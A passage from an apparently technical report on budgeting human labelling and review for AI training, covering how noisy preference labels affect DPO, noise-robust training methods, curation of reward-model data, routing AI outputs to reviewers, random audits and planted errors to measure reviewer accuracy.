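Researchers can measure how much wrong labels harm training by flipping some labels beforehand. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, which were labeled by a language model. They used DPO to train a small Qwen model on the original labels and on sets with some labels flipped, then had a reward model compare the resulting models' answers to 2,000 requests. A 50% win rate against the model trained on the original labels would mean no damage. The models trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of the time with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

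Some tasks tolerate much more noise. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Their corrected loss reached 0.99 even with the flipped labels. By the formula, those 10,000 labels are equivalent to only about 400 perfect ones, so this task probably doesn't need many.

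Flipped labels also do less harm when the two options are nearly equal, since either choice is then almost right. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested this with labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. Win rates fell as the researchers flipped more labels at random, but training was robust to flips that were mostly on close comparisons. Human errors are probably also more common on close comparisons, so experiments that flip labels uniformly at random may overstate the harm from ordinary mistakes.

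### More items or more reviewers per item

A developer with a fixed number of labels can have one person judge each item, or judge fewer items and take a majority vote. If reviewers are 75% accurate and make independent errors, a majority of three is right 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84% of the time. The vote is more accurate than one reviewer, but not by enough to justify three labels:

| Reviewers per item | Accuracy of the majority | Items needed to match one perfect label | Labels needed to match one perfect label |
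|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 84% | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.6 | 8.0 |

With 12,000 labels, single judgements carry as much information as 3,000 perfect ones, while majorities of three carry as much as about 1,900.

A majority vote also discards information about how many reviewers agreed. In this example, a 3–0 vote is right 96% of the time, but a 2–1 vote is right only 75% of the time, no better than one reviewer. A developer who gives unanimous items the right amount of extra weight needs 5.8 labels instead of 6.3, still more than 4.

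The limited evidence from real labels supports the same conclusion. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few labels predict the judgements of a whole panel, using three collections of conversations that several people had labelled for emotion. Spreading a fixed labelling budget across items worked better than concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. In a separate test, a second extra label on the same item reduced prediction error by only 32% to 38% as much as the first extra label.

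When items are expensive to prepare, however, using several reviewers per item can be cheaper than using one. Suppose reviewers are 75% accurate, each judgement costs $0.50 and each item costs $5 to prepare, perhaps because an agent has to run for an hour to produce it. Matching one perfect label then costs 4 × $5.50 = $22 with one reviewer per item, about $14 with three and about $12 with five. At this accuracy, three reviewers per item become cheaper than one once preparing an item costs more than about 1.25 times as much as one judgement.

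Several judgements per item are also better than one when there are no more items to label. If a hospital can collect 1,500 judgements but has only 500 notes of a rare kind, one judgement per note would be worth 125 perfect labels, and three per note would be worth about 236.

A similar trade-off applies to how many answers reviewers compare at once. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends that reviewers pick the best of several answers, rather than the better of two, when human labels are scarce. When labels are cheap, it recommends collecting more comparisons with fewer answers in each.

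Even a developer who favours single judgements needs some items judged twice to measure agreement. In a budget of 12,000 labels, 400 second judgements would take up about 3% and be enough for a fairly precise kappa.

### Errors in a common direction

The formula for reviewers who share working conditions also applies to reviewers who tend to make mistakes on the same items. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, ten reviewers count as:

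10 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3) = 10 / 3.7 ≈ 2.7 independent reviewers

Adding more reviewers hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would count as only 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent reviewers. This strengthens the case for reviewing more items instead, provided that whatever misleads reviewers varies at random from item to item. If the same feature, such as length or a confident tone, misleads them every time, they will repeat the mistake on the additional items.

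Suppose two datasets each have 10,000 pairs and 1,000 wrong labels. In one, the errors are spread evenly, so about 90% of labels are right for every kind of pair, and the model can learn to prefer the better answer in each kind. In the other, all the errors fall on 1,500 pairs that each contain a confident false answer and a plain true one. Reviewers chose the false answer in 1,000 of these pairs, or two-thirds, so the model learns to prefer confident falsehoods even though both datasets are 90% accurate.

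Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in a simulation where a weighted sum of features determined the true preferences. They measured the angle between the true weights and the learned ones, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%:

| Training | Random flips | Flips tied to an irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 9° | 9° |
| Ordinary DPO | 22° | 34° |
| Loss corrected for the flip rate | 22° | 34° |
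| Luo and colleagues' method | 22° | 32° |

The corrected loss reduced the overall error by bringing the size of the weights closer to the truth, but it didn't change their direction. If labels are flipped at random, more data should reduce the remaining angle between the learned and true weights. When the flips depended on a feature, none of the methods tested came close to the result with correct labels, even though each had clean data for choosing its settings.

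Filtering out individual wrong labels doesn't correct for systematic differences between reviewers. In the simulated control tasks of *PrefMoE* (2026), a method with such a filter did worse as more annotators with different preferences contributed to the same number of pairs.

### Twelve million pairs that added almost nothing

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project of Liu and colleagues is the best-documented example of quality mattering more than quantity. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and trained on a curated 26 million. In an experiment on an earlier collection of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set barely improved scores, while adding curated pairs kept raising them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that collection, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had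 70 billion parameters.

People checked only a small part of this data. Their weekly output over nine months comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 judgements, less than 0.5% of the final 26 million. (The paper itself gives only an upper limit of 500,000.) Their judgements fed the automatic curation in several steps:

1. Language models describe each pair, including what the user wanted and how to judge the answers. Reviewers check a small set of pairs and correct these descriptions. The results are the gold labels.
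2. The researchers train a reward model on labels from language models and test it against the gold labels.
3. For each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong, the system finds up to eight similar unchecked pairs. It finds fewer when the reward model is right and confident. At 60% confidence it finds four, and at 90% it finds one.
4. Several language models label the new pairs by vote. Their prompt includes similar pairs with gold labels, so they can follow the reviewers' decisions.
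5. The cycle runs eight times and produces about a million pairs.
6. For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the researchers train a second reward model on gold labels alone. A pair passes if its original label agrees with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the earlier cycles.

The researchers set aside the pairs that failed, then tried reversing their labels and adding them back. Average scores on tests of reward models show how much each part contributed during the eight cycles:

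| Training data | At the start | After eight cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked pairs | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Reviewers helped much more when they had good information. In a separate test with a starting score of 71.0, reviewers who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had descriptions of what the user wanted, and to 3.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI tools. Quick, unaided human judgements would have added little more than the unchecked pairs did.

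The curated data still contains errors. When people checked samples from the automatic stage, they agreed with 86% of the labels the system had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. If the other 14% of kept labels were wrong at random, it would take about 1.9 kept labels to match one perfect label, which hardly matters with 26 million pairs. But the same few models filtered every pair, so their mistakes probably have common causes. A person would need to examine the wrong labels to find what they have in common, because the 86% agreement rate doesn't show it.

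For budgeting, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a label from language models guided by human examples, and $0.01 for an automatically filtered pair. At those prices, $50,000 could pay for 50,000 human labels, 200,000 guided AI labels and 1.5 million automatically filtered pairs. Spent only on human labels, it would buy 100,000.

### Training methods that allow for noise

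A developer can also change the training method so that it expects some labels to be wrong. If L(A over B) is the ordinary loss for a record in which A won, two common changes are:

label smoothing: (1 − e) × L(A over B) + e × L(B over A)

corrected loss: [(1 − e) × L(A over B) − e × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2e)

With label smoothing, training stops widening the gap between two answers once the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 1 − e. The corrected loss, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced for DPO, instead makes larger updates to compensate for the signal lost to wrong labels.

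In the first email example, a correct label shifted the scores in proportion to 0.27, and a mistaken one in proportion to 0.73 in the opposite direction. If 10% of labels are flipped, the shifts become:

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.27 | −0.73 | +0.17 |
| Label smoothing | +0.17 | −0.63 | +0.09 |
| Corrected | +0.395 | −0.855 | +0.27 |

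With the corrected loss, the average shift is the same as with perfect labels. But each flipped label does more harm, so the developer still needs extra data to average out the errors. Both methods use one flip rate for the whole dataset, which the developer has to know or find by trial and error.

Luo and colleagues tested these methods in their experiment with flipped UltraFeedback labels, and gave both of them the true flip rate. They also tested two methods that treat each pair differently: their own, RW-DPO, and an earlier one called PLC-DPO. The table shows win rates against ordinary DPO on unflipped labels:

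| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Corrected loss | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Label smoothing made results worse, as it did for Chowdhury and colleagues on both the film reviews and Anthropic's dataset. But when they trained a separate reward model in another test on the film reviews, the final score rose from 0.78 to 0.87 with smoothing and to 0.94 with the corrected loss.

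RW-DPO gives each label a weight, w, from 1 (trust it) through 0.5 (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it):

P(recorded choice) = w × P(model agrees) + (1 − w) × P(model disagrees)

Training starts with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO). After that, a label keeps its full weight unless the model's predictions clearly contradict it, and stronger contradictions lower the weight further. The developer doesn't need to know what fraction of the labels are flipped, but the model from the initial DPO stage has to be mostly right.

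A single label per item gives limited evidence of whether that label is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even a developer who knew the true scores would guess wrong about whether it was flipped with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|gap|), where e is now the mathematical constant. For two emails with a score gap of 1, that is 27%. In the language model experiment, RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones, so at least half of its flags were wrong.

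The higher win rates may not have come from finding the flipped labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance, yet it won about as often as RW-DPO. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when nobody had flipped any labels, with win rates of 53.8% and 52.8%. They may have been handling errors already in UltraFeedback, or may have kept the model from fitting every label too closely.

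A different approach is possible when each item has several labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), from the machine learning conference ICML, describes a method called RGPO that first estimates how often each reviewer picks A, B or a tie when each of these is the true answer. It then uses those estimates to infer the likely answer for each item, uses the answers to improve the estimates, and repeats until the results stabilize.

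Suppose one reviewer who is 90% accurate picks email A, and two who are 60% accurate pick email B. A majority vote would choose B. If A and B were equally likely to begin with and ties are impossible, the odds for A are (0.9/0.1) / (0.6/0.4)² = 9/2.25, or 4 to 1, so RGPO would choose A. It then drops likely ties and gives the remaining items more weight when reliable reviewers agree. The difference in weight is modest. With the scaling constant set to 1, an evenly split item still gets 57% of the weight of a unanimous one.

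Huang and colleagues tested the method, RGPO, on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 reviewers. With DPO and a Llama model, RGPO raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Just removing the items reviewers said they were least confident about raised it to 45.2%, about half the gain. With a Qwen model, RGPO lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. On their other dataset, drawn from HelpSteer2, the Llama model scored 35.0% with ordinary DPO and 36.7% with RGPO, but 36.9% without preference training. That dataset doesn't identify reviewers, so the researchers treated each position in the list of judgements as one person.

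Other methods concentrate on the items. Pan and colleagues leave out a chosen share of the data, dropping labels that clash with those of similar answers. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the chance of a flip depend on the item. Each method needs different information:

| Method | What the developer must have |
|---|---|
| Label smoothing | A rough flip rate |
| Corrected loss | An accurate flip rate that applies to every item |
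| RW-DPO (Luo and colleagues) | A first model that is mostly right |
| RGPO (Huang and colleagues) | Several labels per item, reviewer identities and enough labels from each reviewer |
| Leaving out suspect labels (Pan and colleagues) | A good guess at the share to keep |
| Item-dependent flips (Xu and colleagues) | A good model of which items attract errors |

RGPO also assumes that each item has one true preference, so a reviewer with unusual but consistent values would get a low reliability score, as Psychiatrist C might have on the boundaries scale. A reviewer who has judged only a few items can also get a low score by chance, as Huang and colleagues found in MultiPref.

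Methods that learn reliability from the labels themselves can make shared errors worse. If three of four reviewers keep choosing the warm email without checking the calendar, RGPO will tend to rate them as reliable and the fourth as unreliable. RW-DPO, starting from a model trained on the same choices, may give the fourth reviewer's labels less weight or reverse them. The developer can prevent this only with information from outside the labels, such as the calendar.

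## Choosing which outputs people review and for how long

Review capacity is the time reviewers have divided by the time each review takes. Suppose an assistant drafts 20,000 emails a week, and five reviewers each spend 30 hours a week checking them. Together they have 9,000 minutes, so at three minutes per email they can check 3,000 emails, or 15%. Checking every email would take about 33 reviewers at the same pace, or the same five reviewers spending 27 seconds per email. If the assistant's output doubles, the reviewed share falls to 7.5%.

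Review speed is hard to predict. In Liu and colleagues' project, one judgement took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes. At those extremes, the five reviewers could check all 20,000 emails or only 1,800, so it is safer to plan from the number of reviews a team actually completes.

### How long to check each output

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search, using a theory that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains a flaw, the chance that a reviewer finds it within V minutes is:

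1 − e^(−V/k)

Here k is the average time it takes to find a flaw. If k is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of flaws in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15, so each extra minute adds less than the one before.

Lijo's main example assumes that k is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a missed flaw costs someone 600 minutes later. Finding a flaw therefore saves 590 minutes. If a share q of drafts contain a flaw, the first minute of checking finds one with a probability of about q/5, and saves about q × 590/5 minutes on average. That is more than the minute it takes only if q is above 5/590, or 0.85%. In general:

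threshold = k / (cost of a missed flaw − cost of a repair)

best checking time = k × log(q / threshold)

At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time is 5 × log(0.10 / 0.0085), or 12.3 minutes. After that, 0.85% of drafts still contain an unfound flaw. This figure is the same for any error rate above 0.85%, because reviewers check a worse model's drafts for longer. A better model therefore saves reviewers time, but they miss just as many flawed drafts until the error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worth the time.

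The model makes several assumptions:

- A draft has at most one flaw that matters.
- Every repair works, and reviewers never flag a sound draft.
- Reviewers know the error rate and want to minimise the total time spent, including other people's.
- Reviewers decide in advance how long to check, and don't stop when they find a flaw.

Lijo also worked out what happens when some of the assumptions fail. If reviewers stop at the first flaw, the share of flawed drafts that get through varies slightly, from 0.84% at an error rate of 2% to 0.60% at 30%. If flaws become easier or harder to find as the check goes on, the formula for checking time no longer holds, but in all 12 of those comparisons, reviewers who overrated the model checked no longer than well-informed ones and let through at least as many flaws. Overrating a model also does more harm than underrating it. In the main example, mistaking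 a 10% error rate for 1% leads to a loss of 33.5 minutes per draft, while mistaking 1% for 10% leads to a loss of about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested the theory on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs containing nine company figures and could look up each one. Its prompt gave the error rate, the time each lookup took (three minutes) and the time lost to a missed error (ten hours). The model checked more when the stated error rate was higher, but it looked up either none or all of the figures in 96% of its reviews, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3% and the true rate was 30%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. An AI's response to times given in its prompt is weak evidence about how people behave, so the formulas are best used for rough planning.

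### Better models yield fewer corrections per hour

Lijo doesn't discuss training data, but the same formulas can estimate how many corrections a developer would collect. The table is a new calculation that uses the costs from Lijo's example:

| Drafts with a flaw | Best checking time per draft | Flaws found per 1,000 drafts | Flaws found per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 292 | 0.98 |
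| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92 | 0.45 |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 22 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 1.5 | 0.11 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, each correction takes about 9 hours of checking instead of 2.2, not counting the repair. That assumes reviewers adjust how long they spend on each draft. If they kept spending 12.3 minutes, they would find only 0.04 flaws per hour instead of about 0.11. A developer who relies on corrections to improve a model should therefore expect each one to take longer to find as the model gets better.

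The best checking time also depends on what the developer wants. The table is for a developer who wants to send out good emails at the lowest total cost. A developer who mainly wants corrections should check more drafts for less time, because reviewers find flaws fastest in the first minutes of checking. Suppose reviewers need one minute to open and understand a draft before they can look for flaws. With k at 5 minutes, they would find the most flaws per hour by checking for another 2.9 minutes, whatever the error rate. At an error rate of 10%, this yields 0.68 corrections per hour, compared with 0.41 for checks of 12.3 minutes. But the shorter checks miss 56% of the flaws, so the approved drafts would be poor examples to train on.

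Choosing which drafts to review can help as much as choosing how long to spend on each. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours for 2,000 drafts. Half are replies to complaints, 10% of which contain a flaw, and half are meeting reminders, 1% of which do. Spending three minutes on every draft would find about 50 flaws. Spending six minutes on each complaint reply and ignoring the reminders would find about 70. Reviewers should start on the reminders only after spending 11.5 minutes on each complaint reply, when the share of replies with an unfound flaw has fallen to 1%, the same as for the reminders. In practice, nobody knows these rates in advance, so developers need a way to estimate which outputs are likely to contain flaws.

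### Sending the most doubtful outputs to people

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is and review its least confident answers. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) compared this with what they call evidence-calibrated selection, a method that learns from reviewers' past corrections. They used GPT-5-mini to classify each change of drugs in the treatment histories of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, as either the start of a new line of therapy (a new stage of treatment) or a continuation of the old one.

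Their method works in rounds:

1. It groups the model's decisions by the type of drug change and by what the model decided.
2. It estimates how often the decisions in each group are wrong. The estimate combines the number that clinicians have overturned with a starting guess, which counts as much as four reviewed decisions.
3. It multiplies the confidence in each of a patient's decisions to get the confidence that the whole history is right.
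4. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest confidence. Their decisions update the estimates and go into the model's prompt as examples.

Suppose we initially guess that 30% of decisions in a group are wrong, and clinicians then overturn one of the six they review. If the guess counts as much as four reviews, the estimated error rate is (1 + 4 × 0.3) / (6 + 4), or 22%. If a patient's history has two such decisions, the confidence that both are right is 0.78 × 0.78, or 61%.

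Oni and colleagues simulated the review on 136 patients whose histories clinicians had already judged. They measured how many patients clinicians would have to review before the share of all patients with an uncorrected error fell to 5%:

| Order of review | Patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence stated by the model | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on clinicians' corrections | 44.6% |
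| Only patients with an error (needs the answers in advance) | 29.8% |

The method worked well because the errors were concentrated. Changes involving a stem cell transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but 34% of the model's errors. Switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of changes but only 5.4% of errors. A task with more evenly spread errors would benefit less. The researchers drew all their simulated groups from the same 136 patients, so the results may not transfer to another hospital or disease.

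A developer with no past corrections can use a second model to look for errors. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labels every item, another estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people review the labels rated most likely to be wrong. The second model usually did best when it was different from the first. The researchers then trained smaller models on the resulting mix of human and model labels. On most of their datasets, these models performed within 2% of models trained entirely on human labels, and the method reduced human work by up to 90%. The tasks included recognising objects in photographs and emotions in short texts, where errors are easier to define than in long answers.

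### Sending outputs where a review would help most

An output can be very likely to be wrong without being a good use of a reviewer's time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by a broader score:

review value = chance of being wrong × ease of repair × severity / cost of review

The researchers compared ranking by review value with ranking by risk alone on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. They had inserted an error into half the answers. When 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk caught about 142 wrong answers and ranking by review value caught 144. But the supplied evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of the errors caught by the risk ranking, compared with about 102 of those caught by the review-value ranking.

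Despite this gain, in one typical run the review-value ranking caught none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied, though it caught nearly all the wrong numbers. It also left more severe errors unreviewed overall. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers decided in advance how easy each type of error was to repair. Even so, the result suggests that if reviewers see only errors that are quick to fix, the training data may contain many corrections of wrong meeting times and few of misleading explanations.

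Another approach is to predict how much a human answer would improve the training data. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, did this for preference pairs. Following earlier work by Miranda and colleagues (2025), they used human labels for some pairs and AI labels for the rest. A small model first estimates the probability, p, that a particular person would prefer answer A. Three larger models make the same estimate, and their average, m, stands in for the unknown truth. The expected error in the small model's label is:

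m × (1 − p)² + (1 − m) × p²

Suppose the small model gives a 90% probability that someone would prefer the warm email. If the larger models also give 90%, the expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If they give 40%, it is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49, so this pair should go to a person. Ranking pairs only by the small model's uncertainty would miss it, because the small model's prediction is wrong but has low uncertainty.

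The method then gives extra weight to people whose preferences the AI currently predicts badly, and to any group the developer wants to prioritise. Ding and colleagues trained models with DPO on four sets of simulated preferences. Models trained with true labels for 20% of pairs and AI labels for the rest closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predicting preferences between models trained only on AI labels and models trained only on true labels. Some of this gain comes from having more true labels, since true labels for a random 20% of pairs would also have closed part of the gap. Nobody has shown that the method does as well with real people, who change their minds and make mistakes.

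### Choosing between correct answers and comparisons

A developer can also vary what reviewers do with each item. A reviewer might write the correct answer, which is slow, or only say which of two AI answers is closer to it. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how to split a budget between these two tasks when the aim is to estimate a quantity, such as an average score. For example, if a correct answer costs $10 and a comparison costs $1, a developer with $1,000 could buy 100 correct answers, or 60 correct answers and 400 comparisons.

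They start with a small set of correct answers and use it to predict how much each kind of label would reduce the uncertainty of the final estimate. A numerical search then sets the probability that each item gets a correct answer, a comparison or no human label, within the budget. In the simpler version, where these probabilities are the same for every item, comparisons are worth buying if:

price of a correct answer / price of a comparison > information from a correct answer / information from a comparison

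Information here means what a label adds to the AI answers the developer already has. If a correct answer adds five times as much information as a comparison but costs ten times as much, the developer should spend some of the money on comparisons.

Comparisons generally can't fully replace correct answers. If two drafts of an email both give the wrong time, choosing the draft that is closer doesn't reveal the right time. Dong and colleagues prove that when correct answers contain information that comparisons lack, the uncertainty grows without limit as the share of correct answers in the data approaches zero.

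They tested the method on simulated data and on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. In both tests, it gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on correct answers, and the intervals still contained the true value about 90% of the time, as intended. The researchers worked out the comparisons from the true scores, so none were wrong, and comparisons made by real reviewers would be less informative.

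### Learning where labels help while collecting them

The methods so far need some prediction of where the AI will fail. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, instead learn this while they spend the budget. They consider a developer who wants an accurate average for each of many tasks, such as the average quality of scheduling emails and of complaint replies. The difficulty of a task is how much human answers still vary after the developer has made the best use of the AI's predictions. If the difficulties were known, the best number of human labels for each task would be proportional to:

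√(importance × difficulty / cost per label)

If complaint replies are four times as difficult as scheduling emails, but equally important and equally expensive to label, they should get twice as many labels.

Because the difficulties are unknown, the procedure begins with three human labels per task. It then repeatedly assigns the next label to the task with the highest value of:

importance × (estimated difficulty + allowance for uncertainty) / (cost per label × labels so far²)

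Each new label improves both the task's average and the estimate of its difficulty. Without the allowance, a task could get too few labels just because its first few answers happened to agree.

In a simulation with 100 tasks, this procedure needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5%. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, an equal split was more accurate, because the procedure sometimes classified a yes-or-no question as easy too early and then collected too few further answers to it. The saving was larger when the researchers made some questions much more important or expensive than others. For a small project with similar tasks, an equal split is simpler and probably as good.

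### Choosing which part of a long output to read

Reviewers may not have time to read a whole run when an AI agent takes hundreds of steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to find where the failure began in each of 95 failed runs. Half the failures began in the first 18% of the run, but they typically became visible much later.

This suggests that a reviewer with limited time should start at the beginning instead of reading only the final answer. An early mistake may look reasonable until later evidence contradicts it. Such evidence appeared before the failure in 72% of the runs, so a reviewer may need to compare early decisions with later results. The main findings rest on an AI's reading of the runs. They also cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often a reviewer would wrongly suspect a sound one.

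### Correcting for selection with a random audit

Routing suspect outputs to reviewers makes reviews more productive, but the reviewed outputs are no longer a random sample. Their error rate is higher than the overall rate, and they overrepresent the kinds of error that the routing method can detect. Outputs that the method doesn't flag get no corrections, even when they are wrong.

Suppose the five reviewers have time for 3,000 of the 20,000 emails. The developer sends them the 2,600 most suspicious, and they find flaws in 520, or 20%. The flaw rate across all 20,000 emails is still unknown. The 20% applies only to the most suspicious emails, and dividing 520 by 20,000 to get 2.6% would assume that the 17,400 unreviewed emails have no flaws.

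The remaining 400 reviews can go to a random audit of those 17,400 emails. If reviewers find 8 flaws, or 2%, the whole group probably contains about 348:

estimated flaws = 520 + 17,400 × 8/400 = 868

The overall error rate is therefore about 4.3%, and routing caught about 60% of the flaws. Because the audit found only 8 flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4% to 6.0%. The audit also shows which kinds of flaw the routing method misses. In a queue like Park and colleagues', reviewers would see overstated claims only through the audit.

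A developer who already has an AI verdict on every email can make the estimate more precise. Ye and colleagues describe the standard correction:

estimate = AI's average for all items + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) in the random sample

Suppose an AI checker flags 1% of the 17,400 emails as flawed. In the random sample of 400, it flags 5 (1.25%), while people find 8 (2%). The corrected estimate is 1% + (2% − 1.25%) = 1.75%, or about 305 flawed emails. The correction works even if the AI is biased, because the sample measures the bias. If the AI's verdicts correlate weakly with people's, giving them less weight in the formula keeps them from adding noise.

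The same idea can correct training data if each reviewed item gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. All 2,600 suspicious emails went to reviewers, so each has a weight of 1. The audited emails each had a 400 in 17,400 chance of selection, so each has a weight of 43.5, representing itself and 42.5 unread emails. Dong and colleagues use this weighting for items with correct answers.

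Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of selection, so a developer who reviews only outputs above a fixed level of suspicion needs a separate audit of the rest. Lin and colleagues also describe random routing in which an item's chance of review is proportional to its estimated chance of error. If the estimated chances for 1,000 items add up to 200 expected errors and people can review 100 items, an item with an estimated 40% chance of error has a 100 × 0.4/200 = 20% chance of review.

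Large weights magnify reviewers' mistakes. If an auditor wrongly approves one email, training counts it as 43.5 approvals. Audited items therefore deserve more review time than ordinary ones, and perhaps a second reviewer. Capping the weights makes training more stable but brings back some of the bias.

An audit can also help a developer decide when to stop checking, but this takes many reviews. In Lijo's example, checking is no longer worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that level, a developer would have to review 352 randomly chosen drafts and find no flaws. At 15 minutes each, that is 88 hours of work, more than half of what the five reviewers can do in a week. Even a model with an error rate of 0.5% would have only a 17% chance of passing this test. Auditors who miss flaws would make the model look better than it is, and a new version of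 the model would need another audit.

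## Planted errors, pay and AI assistance as ways to keep reviewers careful

An audit undercounts flaws if the auditors miss some. The random audit of 400 emails found 8 flaws, but if auditors notice only 60% of flaws, the sample probably contained about 13 (8/0.6). To make this correction, a developer needs the detection rate, which they can't measure from ordinary reviews because nobody knows which flaws the reviewers missed.

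### How many planted errors it takes

A developer can measure the detection rate by planting known errors among the real outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch a share d of n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(d × (1 − d) / n)

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 14 percentage points, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The corrected number of flaws in the audit then ranges from 11 to 17, before allowing for chance in which emails the audit sampled. At this detection rate, narrowing the margin to 10 points takes 93 planted errors, and narrowing it to 5 points takes 369.

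Each of the five email reviewers checks about 600 emails a week. If 2% of those contain a planted error, each reviewer sees 12 a week and spends 36 minutes on them. The developer could estimate the team's detection rate to within 10 percentage points in the second week, but would need nearly eight weeks to estimate a single reviewer's rate that precisely. Anthropic's experiment included one dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers. It measured the group's detection rate to within about 2 points but gives almost no information about any one tester. Someone also has to write each planted error, confirm that it is an error, and remove it before the email goes to a client or into the training data.

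The false alarm rate matters too, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both rates. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, then saw an AI's scores and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away on a five-point scale. The reviewers caught 44% of these planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct scores. Of the revisions they made to their own ratings of the planted items, 17% moved toward the wrong score.

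The experts knew that the assistant could be wrong, and the researchers counted only errors that a viewer could confirm from the video, so detection may be lower in ordinary work. The researchers discarded 8 of their original 34 planted errors as invalid, so even a deliberate mistake can be debatable. Twelve experts each judged 26 errors, for a total of 312 judgements. The margin of error is 6 points if those judgements are independent, but it could be as wide as 19 if the experts all tended to catch the same errors.

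Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) discusses two ways to make them. A developer can alter a correct output, which is easy to do in large numbers but may leave a recognisable pattern. If the answer is a number, a careful reviewer may accept a small alteration as close enough, while a large one is obvious without checking. The developer can instead reuse past model mistakes that someone has corrected. These look like ordinary output, but the supply is limited. Yin and colleagues argue that reviewers would find it hard to spot either kind without checking, but they didn't test this on people.

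Planted errors also need to vary. If every planted error in the emails is a wrong meeting time, reviewers will learn to check the time and skim the rest, so the measured detection rate will rise while the actual rate falls.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Reviewers may also skip the checking because it doesn't pay. Yin and colleagues analyse a reviewer who sees an AI's suggestion and chooses how much effort, e, to spend checking it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

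1. The suggestion is wrong with probability p.
2. If it is wrong, the reviewer notices and corrects it with probability q(e). Otherwise, the reviewer submits it unchanged.
3. The submitted answer is therefore right with probability 1 − p + p × q(e). With no effort at all, it is still right with probability 1 − p.
4. The effort costs the reviewer c(e). If the developer pays R for each correct answer, the reviewer chooses e to maximise R × (1 − p + p × q(e)) − c(e).

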